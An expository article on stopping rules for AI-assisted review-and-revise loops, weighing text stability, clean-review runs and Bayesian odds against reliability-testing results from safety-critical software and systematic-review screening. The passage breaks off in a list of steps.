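# When Reviewers Find Nothing New: Convergence as a Stopping Rule for AI-Assisted Revision

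## The review loop and the rules that end it

In a review loop, a language model writes a draft, a reviewer looks for faults in it, and a model revises the draft to fix them. The cycle repeats until some rule ends it. The reviewer is usually also a language model, often a second copy of the one that wrote the draft, but it can be a person or a test program. Programmers run review loops on code, and researchers have tried them on mathematical proofs, proposals for telescope time, and the instruction files that steer other AI systems.

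The loop can run forever unless the developer supplies a rule for ending it, according to *Loop template workflow agent*, a documentation page for ADK, Google's toolkit for building AI agents. The obvious rule is to stop when the reviewers report nothing more. It is less clear that this is a good rule, because reviewers miss some faults and imagine others, and a revision can break something that was fine.

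### The loop step by step

The piece of work under revision is the *artifact*. It can be code, a report, a proof or a dataset. Before the first review somebody has to write down which faults matter, since otherwise a remark about a comma weighs as much as a remark about a wrong total. A *defect* is a fault that matters by that standard. The loop then runs like this:

1. A model drafts the artifact.
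2. A reviewer reads it. If the reviewer reports that the artifact has a defect, that report is a *flag*, and it is a flag whether or not the defect exists. A review that raises no flag is a *clean review*.
3. If there is a flag, a model revises the artifact in response.
4. The program that runs the loop checks its stopping rule, and either hands over the artifact or goes back to step 2.

A *round* is one review, plus the revision that follows if the review reports a fault. Nobody edits the text after a clean review, so several clean reviews in a row are readings of the same version, even though the log lists them as separate rounds. In an ordinary loop, a fault reported by one reviewer leads to a revision before the next review, so the next reviewer reads a different version. Some developers instead give several reviewers a *frozen version*, which nobody edits until all of them have reported.

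Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop of this kind for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Their verifier checks each proof line by line and classifies each issue it finds as a critical error or a gap in justification. An optional step removes mistaken findings. The model then corrects the proof, and the verifier checks it again. The loop can also end in rejection if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up. With repeated attempts at each problem, the pipeline solved five of the six 2025 problems with each of three leading models.

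The reviewer's *detection rate* is the chance that one review flags an artifact that has a defect, and its *false-alarm rate* is the chance that one review flags an artifact that has none. Flagging a defective artifact counts as a detection even if the reviewer flags it for the wrong reason.

Two more rates describe the revision. The *repair rate* is the chance that one revision makes a defective artifact sound, and the *damage rate* is the chance that one revision makes a sound artifact defective. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, reports an example of damage from an audit-and-fix loop over eight instruction files, about 7,150 lines in all, for a group of AI agents that process work tickets. A fix in the fifth round removed a setting from one file, which made an entry in the change history false. The sixth round caught the error. Wang,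 Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, also found damage in a loop for telescope proposals. When a reviewer failed to point to the exact passage at fault, the authoring model often rewrote unrelated sections, and occasionally text that had been correct. After the team required reviewers to cite the passage, the revisions became more precise.

### A running example

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a reminder email brings customers back. An AI agent writes a short script that reads the table of orders and compares customers who got the email with those who did not. It also writes a two-page report, and the main finding is that 14 percent of the emailed customers ordered again, against 11 percent of the others. The script and the report together are the artifact. The shop's standard, set in advance, defines a defect as a fault that changes a number in the report or the conclusion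 a reader would draw, so an ugly chart does not count.

The draft has an error because the script counts orders that customers later returned for a refund. Without those orders, both groups are at 10 percent, so the email has no effect.

The reviewer has a detection rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2. It flags the version with the refund mistake six times in ten and returns a clean review the other four times. It also flags a corrected version two times in ten, for instance by objecting that the script counts some customers twice when an earlier line already removes the duplicates.

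Both rates are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Real rates vary a great deal with the text and the kind of defect. Calboreanu planted five defects in a specification of about 114 lines and had one model from each of four companies audit it three times. The models found between four and five defects on average. That is well above 0.6, but the text was very short, and the models worked from a checklist that came from the same study as the types of defect. Late in a loop, the easy defects are gone, so the decision to stop depends on the detection rate for the defects that remain, which the average hides. One of the four models, Grok 4.3, missed the same planted defect in all three runs. If that had been the only defect left, three reviews by Grok would not have found it.

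### Stopping rules in use

Developers have settled on a handful of rules.

- A fixed number of rounds. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) sets the limit at three, because quality scores levelled off at about that point.
- A small change in the text. The loop ends when a new version is nearly identical to the one before, usually by some numerical measure of similarity.
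- A flat score. A model grades every version, and the loop ends when the grade stops rising.
- Passing tests. *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* describes a coding agent that writes, tests and iterates until the code is "bug-free" and meets its specification.
- One reviewer's approval. In ADK's worked example a critic reads a short story and ends the loop by replying with the exact words "No major issues found."
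- Several clean reviews in a row, or the *clean-run rule*: stop after a set number of them. Huang and Yang set the number at five, while *LOCA* (2025), a method for cleaning collections of scientific questions and answers, leaves it as a setting.

Working systems combine these rules. Wang and colleagues stop when the similarity between drafts exceeds 0.90 and the score has improved by less than one point, or after three rounds regardless. ADK limits its critic to five rounds. *Adversarial Review* (2026) requires both a reviewer and a critic of that reviewer to approve at the first attempt.

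*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a stopping rule in daily use at OpenAI, where a team built an internal software product of about a million lines in five months without writing any of the code by hand. For each proposed change, the team instructs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review its own work, request further reviews from other agents, respond to the feedback, and "iterate in a loop until all agent reviewers are satisfied". People may also review the change but do not have to. Lopopolo does not report how many defects got past the agent reviewers. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop", so the reviewers had clearly accepted work that the engineers found unsatisfactory, although much of the problem may have been untidiness that no standard set beforehand would count as a defect.

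Programmers call this pattern a Ralph Wiggum loop, or Ralph loop. Codex has had a version built in since April 2026. According to *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026), the agent keeps going until it judges that it has reached its goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the small units of text developers use to measure a model's work.

Running out of budget or rounds gives no information about whether the artifact is finished, so a loop that hits its limit should probably not label its work the same way as one that stopped because the work was done. *Iterative Repair Loops with Codex CLI* (2026) sends the work to a person at that point. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026), on a system that improves reviews of research papers, includes deferral in the stopping rule itself. The system stops only when no serious concern remains open, continues when another planned round has something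 definite to work on, and defers when the decision needs missing material or an expert's judgment. The shop's report could easily be deferred, since more review will not settle whether a refunded order counts as a customer coming back if only the shop can decide that, as may be the case.

### Three meanings of convergence

People say a loop has *converged* to mean any of three different conditions: the text has stopped changing, the reviewers have stopped objecting, or the defects are gone. The shop cares about the defects. It would accept a report that changed in every round, or one that a reviewer still objected to, if the numbers were right.

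One of these conditions can easily hold without the others. If the refund mistake stays in the report, a reviewer with a detection rate of 0.6 will still return a clean review four times in ten. The reviewer then has no objections and the text is stable, but the headline is wrong. In another case, the reviewer flags the mistake every time and the model only rewords the text lightly in response. Wang and colleagues called this "model inertia" after finding that the drafts barely changed from round to round, and that sometimes the reviewer's comments barely changed either. The text is then stable while the reviewer is still objecting, possibly with good reason. Even after somebody fixes the mistake, the reviewer can keep raising false alarms about a correct report.

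A stopping rule can use only what the loop records. The loop stores every version and every review, so a program can compare versions and count flags, but it has no list of the actual defects. A defect is a mismatch between the artifact and the standard (in the example, between a line of the script and what customers did with their money), and the loop records it only if a reviewer or test reports it. If the shop had a procedure that reported every defect and nothing else, it would use that procedure as the reviewer, and a review with no flags would mean that the report was sound. A detection rate of 0.6 means that the shop has no such procedure.

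Tests are occasionally an exception. Huang and Yang note that a proof which passes Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, is certain to be sound. Few artifacts can be checked that conclusively. A test of the shop's script can confirm that it runs and that the two groups add up to the full list of customers, but it will catch the refund mistake only if whoever wrote the tests was thinking about refunds. For most work, then, a passing test suite is like another reviewer that finds no problems. It is more consistent than a language model but checks for a much narrower range of mistakes.

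Calboreanu's audit found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects over nine rounds, and stopped at the zero. Calboreanu notes that the zero shows the files were consistent with each other on the points the checklist covered, but doesn't establish that they were correct. The auditing models also came from the same family, Anthropic's Claude, as the model that wrote the files. Calboreanu recommends that anyone repeating the audit wait for two clean passes in a row.

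### The two errors

Because the rule works from text and flags, it can stop while the artifact still has a defect or continue when no useful work is left. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, finds both errors with a plain round counter. On an easy question, the loop keeps running after the answer is good, and on a hard one, it may run out of rounds before the answer is finished.

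If the shop's loop stops with the refund mistake still in the report, the shop will email every customer because of a three-point gain that does not exist. The loop will look efficient and successful, but the harm will fall later on people who had no part in the review and may well trust the report more because it passed one. A round that finds few defects can be misleading. Calboreanu's fourth round found only two, and the next four rounds found fourteen more. Among them was the one Calboreanu considers the most consequential, a field that one agent wrote as "priority_score" and the next agent expected as "fix_priority". This mismatch, found in round eight, could have produced empty results with no error message. Round four found so few defects partly because the auditors did not read all eight files together until round six, so they were not yet in a position to see the mismatch.

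If the loop continues after the report is sound, the shop pays for reviews it does not need and waits longer for an answer. Shrivastava compared several stopping rules on the same drafts, which a writer and a critic produced for 60 test questions in up to six rounds. The rule that required the critic's approval ran to the limit every time. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the first drafts scored 0.700 and the sixth drafts scored 0.670. The gap is small enough to be noise, but the extra rounds produced no measurable improvement, and stopping at the first draft used 86 percent fewer tokens. The experiment used a small model to write, criticise and grade short answers, and a long report might well gain more from revision.

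Continuing to review a correct report wastes effort and can also damage the report. Two in ten reviews of the shop's sound report flag a problem that isn't there. Each flag triggers a revision, which can introduce an error with a probability equal to the damage rate. If the next review misses that error, the loop stops with a flawed report, the same result as stopping too soon but after more work.

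Which error is worse depends on what happens after the loop. Lopopolo's team puts few barriers between a finished change and the shared code, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that this would be irresponsible in a team that produced changes more slowly. Huang and Yang, by contrast, required five clean passes because a single hole can invalidate an Olympiad proof. The shop is somewhere between the two. With its reviewer's rates fixed at 0.6 and 0.2, it cannot reduce both errors just by changing the number of clean reviews it requires. Requiring more makes it less likely that the refund mistake will be missed, but gives a sound report more chances to draw a false alarm.

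## When the text stops changing

The stopping rule that takes the least work compares each new version with the previous one and ends the loop when the two are nearly the same, so it needs no reviewer. Many methods in numerical computing use a similar rule, improving an estimate step by step and stopping once the steps become tiny. In that setting there is often a proof that the rule works, but the proof depends on a condition that a language model may well not meet.

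### Fixed points and contractions

Treat one revision as a function that takes in a text and returns a text. A *fixed point* is a text that the function returns unchanged. A *contraction* is a function that brings any two texts closer together: the distance between the outputs is at most c times the distance between the inputs, for a single constant c below 1. The mathematician Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and that repeating the function leads there from any start. (The space must have no gaps, which is true of any finite collection of texts.)

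Call the distance from one version to the next a step. Under a contraction, each step is at most c times the one before. If the last step was s, the next is at most cs, the one after that at most c²s, and all the steps still to come add up to at most

cs + c²s + c³s + … = s × c/(1 − c).

The remaining distance is at most equal to the last step when c = 0.5, but it can be 99 times the last step when c = 0.99. If the shop's report changes by 8 percent, then 4, then 2, and every later revision also halves the change, the final version is at most 2 percent away. If the changes are instead 2.00, 1.98 and 1.96 percent, the last step is about the same size, but the same formula gives a limit of 194 percent, which is useless because a text can't change by more than 100 percent.

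Without a fixed c, shrinking steps don't guarantee a limit. In the harmonic series, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows past any bound because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The ratio between neighbouring steps is always below 1 but approaches 1, so no single c below 1 bounds every ratio. A rule that stopped at a step of 0.01 would stop at the hundredth step, although the remaining steps would add up to an unlimited distance. Edits to a text come in whole characters, so real steps can't shrink forever without reaching zero. Still, a loop of five or six rounds shows only the start of a sequence, and the bound depends on steps that nobody has seen yet.

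A language model can hardly be a contraction over all texts, since it would then have a single fixed point and would eventually turn the shop's report and a proposal for telescope time into the same document. It could be one over the versions of a single report. An earlier version of Shrivastava's study claimed that a loop between a writer and a critic was a contraction, but Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nothing established a constant below 1 and because the model does not return the same output every time. The measurements don't support the claim either. The steps got smaller on average, but they shrank every time in only about 5 percent of runs, and a contraction would need that in all of them. Shrivastava kept a proof that the loop ends, which relies only on the cap of six rounds and would hold whatever the drafts said.

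### Why a sampled text never quite settles

A language model usually picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks the less likely ones. The model may therefore edit a report on one run and leave the same report unchanged on another. Repeated revision is a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probability of each possible next version depends only on the current version. This process can settle into a *stationary distribution*, a set of probabilities that another revision does not change, even while the text itself keeps changing.

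Suppose a report is finished except for one sentence, which the model can word in two ways, A and B. In each round, the model has a 30 percent chance of changing A to B and a 10 percent chance of changing B to A. After many rounds, the chance that the report has wording A is close to 25 percent, whichever wording it started with. The gap between the current probability and 25 percent shrinks to 0.6 of its size each round, so there is a constant below 1 here too, but it applies to the probabilities rather than the text. The text itself keeps changing in 15 percent of rounds on average, however many rounds are run.

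*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) gives a proof of this kind for repeated rewriting in general. The influence of the first draft shrinks geometrically, at a rate that depends on a quantity called the spectral gap (1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the example). The proof assumes that only the wording changes, so rewrites of a report with the refund mistake would settle into a distribution of reports that all contain it.

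Even this kind of settling is not certain. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that a chain may have several sets of versions that it cannot leave once it enters them, or may alternate indefinitely. They had four fairly small models rephrase the opening sentences of 450 documents 50 times in a row. When the models always took the most likely token, the sentences soon stopped changing or fell into a short cycle. One model alternated between "begin" and "start" from one round to the next. With random sampling, the models produced far more distinct sentences, and whole paragraphs rarely repeated word for word.

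### Ten edits of an abstract

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, ran the experiment on longer texts with a stronger model. They gave GPT-5.5 the abstracts of 50 papers from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and had it edit each one ten times in a row. They measured a step by counting the characters inserted, deleted or replaced and dividing by the length of the longer version. At the default temperature, the average step in round t, counting from zero, came close to

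0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070.

The first term falls quickly, to about 40 percent of its previous value each round. The second stays constant at 0.7 percent of the characters, or about ten in an abstract of 1,500. A model choosing between equally good wordings would produce this sort of floor. By a looser standard (edits under 2 percent and word counts within 3 percent, twice in a row), every abstract settled, after 2.4 rounds on average. But these abstracts were already published and had little left to change. At temperature 0, where the model takes the likeliest token, the first edit changed only 6 percent of the characters.

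An unchanged version turned out to be weaker evidence of convergence than it looks. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 28 came back unchanged in the last round, so at least 19 changed again after a round with no changes. At temperature 0, all 50 came back unchanged at least once, yet 4 changed in the last round, which could not happen if the same input always produced the same output. Fifteen abstracts from ICML 2020 behaved in much the same way.

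Wu and colleagues also tested whether the settled versions were better. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, compared the original, first edit and tenth edit of ten abstracts and rated the tenth edit best every time. It also gave all three versions full marks for technical fidelity. This is some evidence that the prose became clearer, though the only judge was another language model. It doesn't show that the abstracts were true, because the judge couldn't check them against the experiments. The researchers had also instructed GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim and number and leave alone any sentence that was already optimal, so some of the stability must come from those instructions. An editor following them would improve the wording of the shop's report but keep both the 14 percent and the 11 percent.

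### Distance in meaning, and a score beside it

Counting characters gives a new comma the same weight as a new digit. Shrivastava measures change in meaning instead, by turning each draft into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The full rule runs four tests in order:

1. Stop if the critic approves the draft.
2. Stop if the distance between successive embeddings has stayed below 0.06 for two rounds.
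3. Stop if a judge model's quality score has failed to rise.
4. Stop after six rounds regardless.

The test questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer combines facts from several passages. The table compares each rule with running all six rounds.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, always | 3.0 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| Embedding distance, with the six-round cap | 3.9 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
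| All four tests | 2.4 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Best round, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | 170% more | +0.115 |

The full rule stopped soonest of the three practical rules but still used more than twice as many tokens as never stopping early, because the judge graded every draft. It produced no measurable gain in quality. The distance test alone saved tokens, but a plain counter set to three saved more at about the same quality, so it's unclear what measuring the meaning added on these short answers. Shrivastava takes the last row as a sign that a better draft usually existed but that none of the signals could be used to identify it. Some of that gap is probably luck, because the highest of six noisy grades will be above the typical grade even when the drafts are equally good.

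In one run Shrivastava describes, an answer grew from 110 words to 162 while its embedding moved by only 0.007. A measure that barely registers fifty extra words could easily miss a change from 14 to 10. A character count doesn't solve the problem either, because correcting the refund mistake changes a line of the script and a few figures in the report, perhaps 1 percent of the artifact. So even if a loop is proven to have at most 2 percent of change remaining, that 2 percent could include the whole defect.

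AstroReview's gate adds a second signal by requiring a score gain of less than one point as well as a similarity above 0.90. Wang and colleagues require both because either could occur by chance. Model inertia can produce a near-duplicate draft, and random variation in the grading can keep a score level. In their results, the average score fell by 0.99 points after the first revision, while the share of proposals the reviewer accepted rose from about 33 to 99 percent. The score test alone would have classed the average proposal as stagnant despite that rise.

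Requiring both signals works well when each would mislead for a separate reason, but less well when one cause can produce both. For example, if the model makes only cosmetic edits, the new draft is more than 0.90 similar to the old one, and a reviewer who reads almost the same text will probably give it almost the same score. Revision then stops with the fault still in place. The score also depends on a reviewer who can recognise a bad proposal, and in its fullest configuration AstroReview's reviewer rejected only 47 percent of the abstracts that the team had deliberately degraded. The team fairly objects that those abstracts still described attractive science, but the score remains untested on proposals that a real panel had turned down.

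### Cycles

A loop can also keep changing the text without making progress. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in succession and found that each paraphrase tended to resemble the one two rounds earlier. They scored this resemblance from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every paraphrase exactly repeats the one two rounds earlier. Llama3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. Switching among four prompts or four models did not break the pattern. Raising the temperature did not break it either, until the output became nonsense.

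Asking a model to polish paragraphs also gave a score of 0.86. A high score alone doesn't show that the text is alternating, because a text that had stopped changing would score 1. Comparing all 15 versions with one another reveals an alternation. If a stopping rule compares each version only with the previous one, a two-step cycle will look like steady change and the loop will run to its limit. Comparing each version with all earlier ones takes little extra computation and detects such cycles, including those where one round "fixes" an invented bug and the next restores the original.

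Differences in the instructions probably explain much of why paraphrases alternate while Wu and colleagues' abstracts settled. A model that has to paraphrase must change something, and returning to the wording before last is a natural way to do so, whereas Wu's prompt allowed the model to leave a good sentence alone.

Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, saw both behaviours in one experiment. They asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 Java files more readable, five times in a row. Under a general prompt, the share of lines left unchanged rose from 45 percent in the first round to 76, 86, 89 and then 92 percent. When the prompt stressed variable names, the model was still changing names in the later rounds, on about 20 percent of the lines in the original files, but it made few other changes.

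### What the reviser prefers

Peitek and colleagues interpret the settling as a sign that the model has an internal idea of readable code. They also started from damaged copies of each file, some with meaningless names and some with no comments, and all the copies drifted towards a similar style. However, the originals and the copies without comments became less alike as they moved towards that style. Their similarity fell from 0.98 to about 0.87 on the team's measure, which covers only changed lines.

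The team also didn't measure whether the code became more readable. They ran the existing unit tests for 154 of the files, and the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point with each round. The new failures typically involved edge cases such as empty input. The code was therefore becoming slightly less correct as it stabilized.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked a model to alter a small program 300 times and accepted every valid alteration, whether or not it was an improvement. In 87 percent of the runs, more than 93 percent of the alterations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation by a conventional algorithm did not converge in a comparable way. A model can evidently settle into recurring forms even when its changes aren't judged for quality, so convergence alone isn't evidence that a text has met a standard.

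A stable text shows that this model, under this prompt, would change little more, which is a sensible reason to stop using it to polish. A different prompt or model may start the changes again, as the renaming did. If the shop prompts only for clearer writing, the report can stop changing without any model having checked how the script handles refunds.

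## What a run of clean reviews shows

A clean review is better evidence than an unchanged text because a reviewer has looked for defects. Its strength depends on how often that reviewer would raise no flag even if the text had defects. The calculation is short with the running example's detection rate of 0.6 and false-alarm rate of 0.2, but it rests on several assumptions that stopping a loop on a clean run can easily violate.

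### One review at a time

The arithmetic is easier in odds than in percentages. If the shop's report has a 50 percent chance of containing a defect, the odds are 1 to 1, and a 75 percent chance is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by a ratio: how likely the evidence is if there is a defect, divided by how likely it is if there is none. For a clean review this gives

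new odds = old odds × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

The shop's reviewer returns a clean review for 4 in 10 defective reports and 8 in 10 sound ones, so each clean review halves the odds that the report has a defect. Suppose half of all drafts like this one have a defect. After one clean review, the odds of a defect are 1 to 2, or a 33 percent chance. After three they are 1 to 8, or 11 percent, and after five they are 1 to 32, or 3 percent.

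The result is sensitive to the detection rate. The table starts from even odds and keeps the false-alarm rate at 0.2.

| Clean reviews | Detection rate 0.6 | Detection rate 0.4 | Detection rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 43% | 47% |
| 3 | 11% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 3% | 19% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5% | 21% |

The false-alarm rate also matters, even though a clean review contains no alarm. If the reviewer flagged half of all sound reports, a clean review would multiply the odds of a defect by 0.8 instead of 0.5, and three clean reviews would still leave a 34 percent chance of a defect. A reviewer that flags sound and defective reports equally often provides no evidence, however many clean reviews it returns.

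The 3 percent figure holds only if all of these are true:

- Half of such drafts really do have a defect. If four in five do, five clean reviews leave 11 percent.
- The detection rate is right for whatever defect may be in this report, and not just on average.
- The false-alarm rate is right for this report, supposing it is sound.
- Nobody edits the report between the reviews, which is always true within a clean run.
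- The reviews are independent: given that the report has a defect (or that it has none), the result of one review does not change the chances for the next. Copies of one model may well miss the same thing, in which case five clean reviews could be worth little more than one.
- The calculation includes every review, flags as well as clean ones.

A clean-run rule violates the last condition by design.

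### The reviews before the run

Each flag multiplies the odds of a defect by 3, because the reviewer flags 6 in 10 defective reports and 2 in 10 sound ones. Suppose the reviewer flags the shop's report twice, the model responds each time by rewording a sentence that has nothing to do with refunds, and three clean reviews follow. A loop that requires three clean reviews in a row now stops. If the odds started even, they are now 3 × 3 × ½ × ½ × ½, or 9 to 8. The chance that the report has the defect is 53 percent, slightly higher than before any review.

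If the first three reviews had been clean, the chance would have been 11 percent, yet the rule treats both cases alike. After two flags, the shop would need seven clean reviews in a row to bring the chance down to 11 percent.

Early flags matter less if the revisions work. If each revision had a repair rate of 0.5 and did no damage, two flags and three clean reviews would leave about a 6 percent chance of a defect. With a repair rate of 0.1, the chance would be 30 percent. Anyone who looks only at the final run is therefore assuming that the revisions fixed the problems the reviewers flagged, which is what the process is meant to check.

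A long enough loop will pass anything. If the refund mistake is in the report and no revision ever removes it, each review still has a 40 percent chance of being clean. The average wait for three clean reviews in a row is

1/0.4 + 1/0.4² + 1/0.4³ ≈ 24 rounds.

A sound report takes about five rounds on average. If a report took 24 rounds, with 14 flags and 10 clean reviews of essentially the same text, the odds of a defect would be more than 4,000 to 1. Anyone who read the full record would see a strong warning, but the loop would still release the report, labelled as having passed three reviews in a row.

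Limiting the number of rounds helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. The chance that an unrepaired report passes its first three reviews is 0.4³, or about 6 percent. Its chance of passing three in a row within ten rounds is 31 percent, compared with 96 percent for a sound report that nobody damages. A manager who knows only that the loop met its rule within ten rounds should therefore put the chance of a defect at 25 percent, rather than the 11 percent that applies when the first three reviews are clean. Without a limit, every report eventually meets the rule, sound or not, so meeting it is not by itself evidence that a report is sound.

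The reason the loop stopped, even if it was a clean run, does not affect the odds as long as they are calculated from every review. The error comes from discarding the earlier rounds and treating the last three reviews as if someone had picked them in advance.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe the same problem in testing software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility company offered to show, with 99 percent confidence, that the software would fail in fewer than one in a thousand of the situations that call for a shutdown. If every failure rate is assumed to be equally likely at the start, this takes 4,602 simulated shutdowns without a failure. Under the proposal, if one failed, the engineers would fix the fault and run the same test again from the beginning. Littlewood and Wright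 point out that even software that nobody ever fixed would pass if the engineers repeated the test often enough, although each restart gives the software no credit for its earlier successes.

Their alternative counts every simulated shutdown since testing began. One failure raises the required total from 4,602 to 6,635, and two raise it to 8,402. After a failure at number 1,000, the software must get through another 5,635 without failing, which is a harder test than the original. After a failure at number 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more. Littlewood and Wright thought a failed test should always make the next one harder, and they found that it does if the goal is to predict a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 46 shutdowns. The total after one failure is then 9,229, so even the latest possible failure leads to a longer second test.

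These rules are cautious in giving no credit for a successful fix, but Littlewood and Wright admit that they are not cautious enough in ignoring the chance that a fix introduces a new fault. A shop that copied the idea should also count each flag on its report for less than a failure in the reactor test, because a flag may be a false alarm, whereas the reactor engineers could tell for certain whether a simulated shutdown had worked.

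### The rule of three

A cruder calculation than Bayes' rule needs no starting probability, only a count of trials. If something fails with probability p in each trial, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large enough to make this less than 5 percent, a record with no failures would be surprising. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why the reactor test needed about 4,600 shutdowns to show a failure rate below one in a thousand.

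The rule is useful when each trial checks something different. Suppose someone at the shop draws 300 orders at random, checks by hand how the script counted each one, and finds no mistakes. The script then miscounts at most about 1 percent of orders. That could still mean up to about 400 errors in 40,000 orders, but they would probably not turn a real effect into a false one unless most of them fell in the same group.

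Repeated reviews of one report give a much weaker result. After five clean reviews, the exact upper bound on the chance that this reviewer flags this report is 45 percent (3/n is too rough for so few trials). The five reviews are good evidence against a defect that the reviewer would flag six times in ten, but they do not rule out one that it would flag three times in ten.

The shop might also want to know how often its loop lets a defect through. Each trial would then be a finished report, checked by someone who can find out whether the numbers are right. Sixty such reports without a defect would indicate a failure rate below 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 defect-free reports, or nearly sixty years at one report a week.

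### Failures too rare to test for

For software that controls aircraft, the waiting time is impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A good estimate also needs more than one failure, so the test would have to run even longer.

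The history of repairs does not seem to shorten the test enough to make it practical. To use that history, engineers fix each bug they find, note how much longer the program then runs before failing, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over six stages of repair, close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They extended the line and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The program would need to run for about 340,000 years before the 23rd bug was likely to appear. This estimate also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the measured range.

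Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion through Bayes' rule in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). So 1,000 hours without a failure give an even chance of another 1,000, and an even chance of another billion would require a billion hours of testing. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must already believe the median is roughly that long before testing, so the test adds almost nothing.

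Repairing software brings diminishing returns, for a reason that also applies to review loops. Engineers tend to find and remove the faults that show up most often first, so the ones that remain rarely show up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A reviewer reads a text rather than running it and could in principle spot such a fault on the first day, which is a good reason to review software as well as test it. But how strongly a clean review suggests that no such faults remain depends on how often the reviewer detects them, and that rate is hardest to measure for faults that almost never cause trouble.

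Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, and AI reviews are cheap too, but running more tests does not by itself remove these limits. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their argument and agreed that faster machines allow far longer tests. The limit then depends on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. In a review loop the reviewer does the marking, so a thousand clean reviews from a reviewer that does not know about refunds leave the refund mistake in place. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected reports that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

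### Fifty irrelevant papers in a row

Researchers in medicine and other fields have tried a rule similar to the clean-run rule on real work where the right answer is known. In a *systematic review*, a team tries to find every study that bears on a question. A database search returns thousands of papers, and people read the titles and abstracts to pick out the relevant ones. To save time, a program learns from their choices and keeps moving the papers most likely to be relevant to the front. Eventually nearly every paper that comes up is irrelevant, and a common rule is to stop after a set number of irrelevant papers in a row, such as 50 or 100.

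Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested stopping rules on 21 collections of papers that people had already fully screened for relevance. They simulated the screening 100 times for each collection, starting with 200 random papers and then taking 20 at a time from the top of the ranking. The target was a *recall*, or share of relevant papers found, of at least 95 percent. Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row saved 41 percent of the reading on average but missed the target in 39 percent of cases. Another rule estimates the number of relevant papers from the first random sample and stops when the team has found 95 percent of that number. It missed the target in about 40 percent of cases and most often saved no reading.

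The rule of three shows the problem with the count of 50. Finding no relevant papers in a random sample of 50 suggests that less than about 6 percent of the unread papers are relevant. In one collection, the simulated team had found 45 of the 47 relevant papers with 5,029 still unread. Six percent of 5,029 is about 300, but three more relevant papers would have been enough to put recall below the target. The ranking helps because the next 50 papers should be more likely than average to be relevant, but how much it helps depends on how good it is.

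Callaghan and Müller-Hansen replaced the fixed run with a test that takes the unread pile into account:

1. Stop following the ranking and draw papers at random from those still unread.
2. Work out the smallest number of relevant papers in the unread pile that would mean the team had missed its recall target.
3. Calculate how likely it would be, with that many in the pile, to draw as few relevant papers as the team has drawn. The formula is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a finite pile without putting anything back.
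4. Stop if that probability is below 5 percent. Otherwise draw another paper and calculate again.

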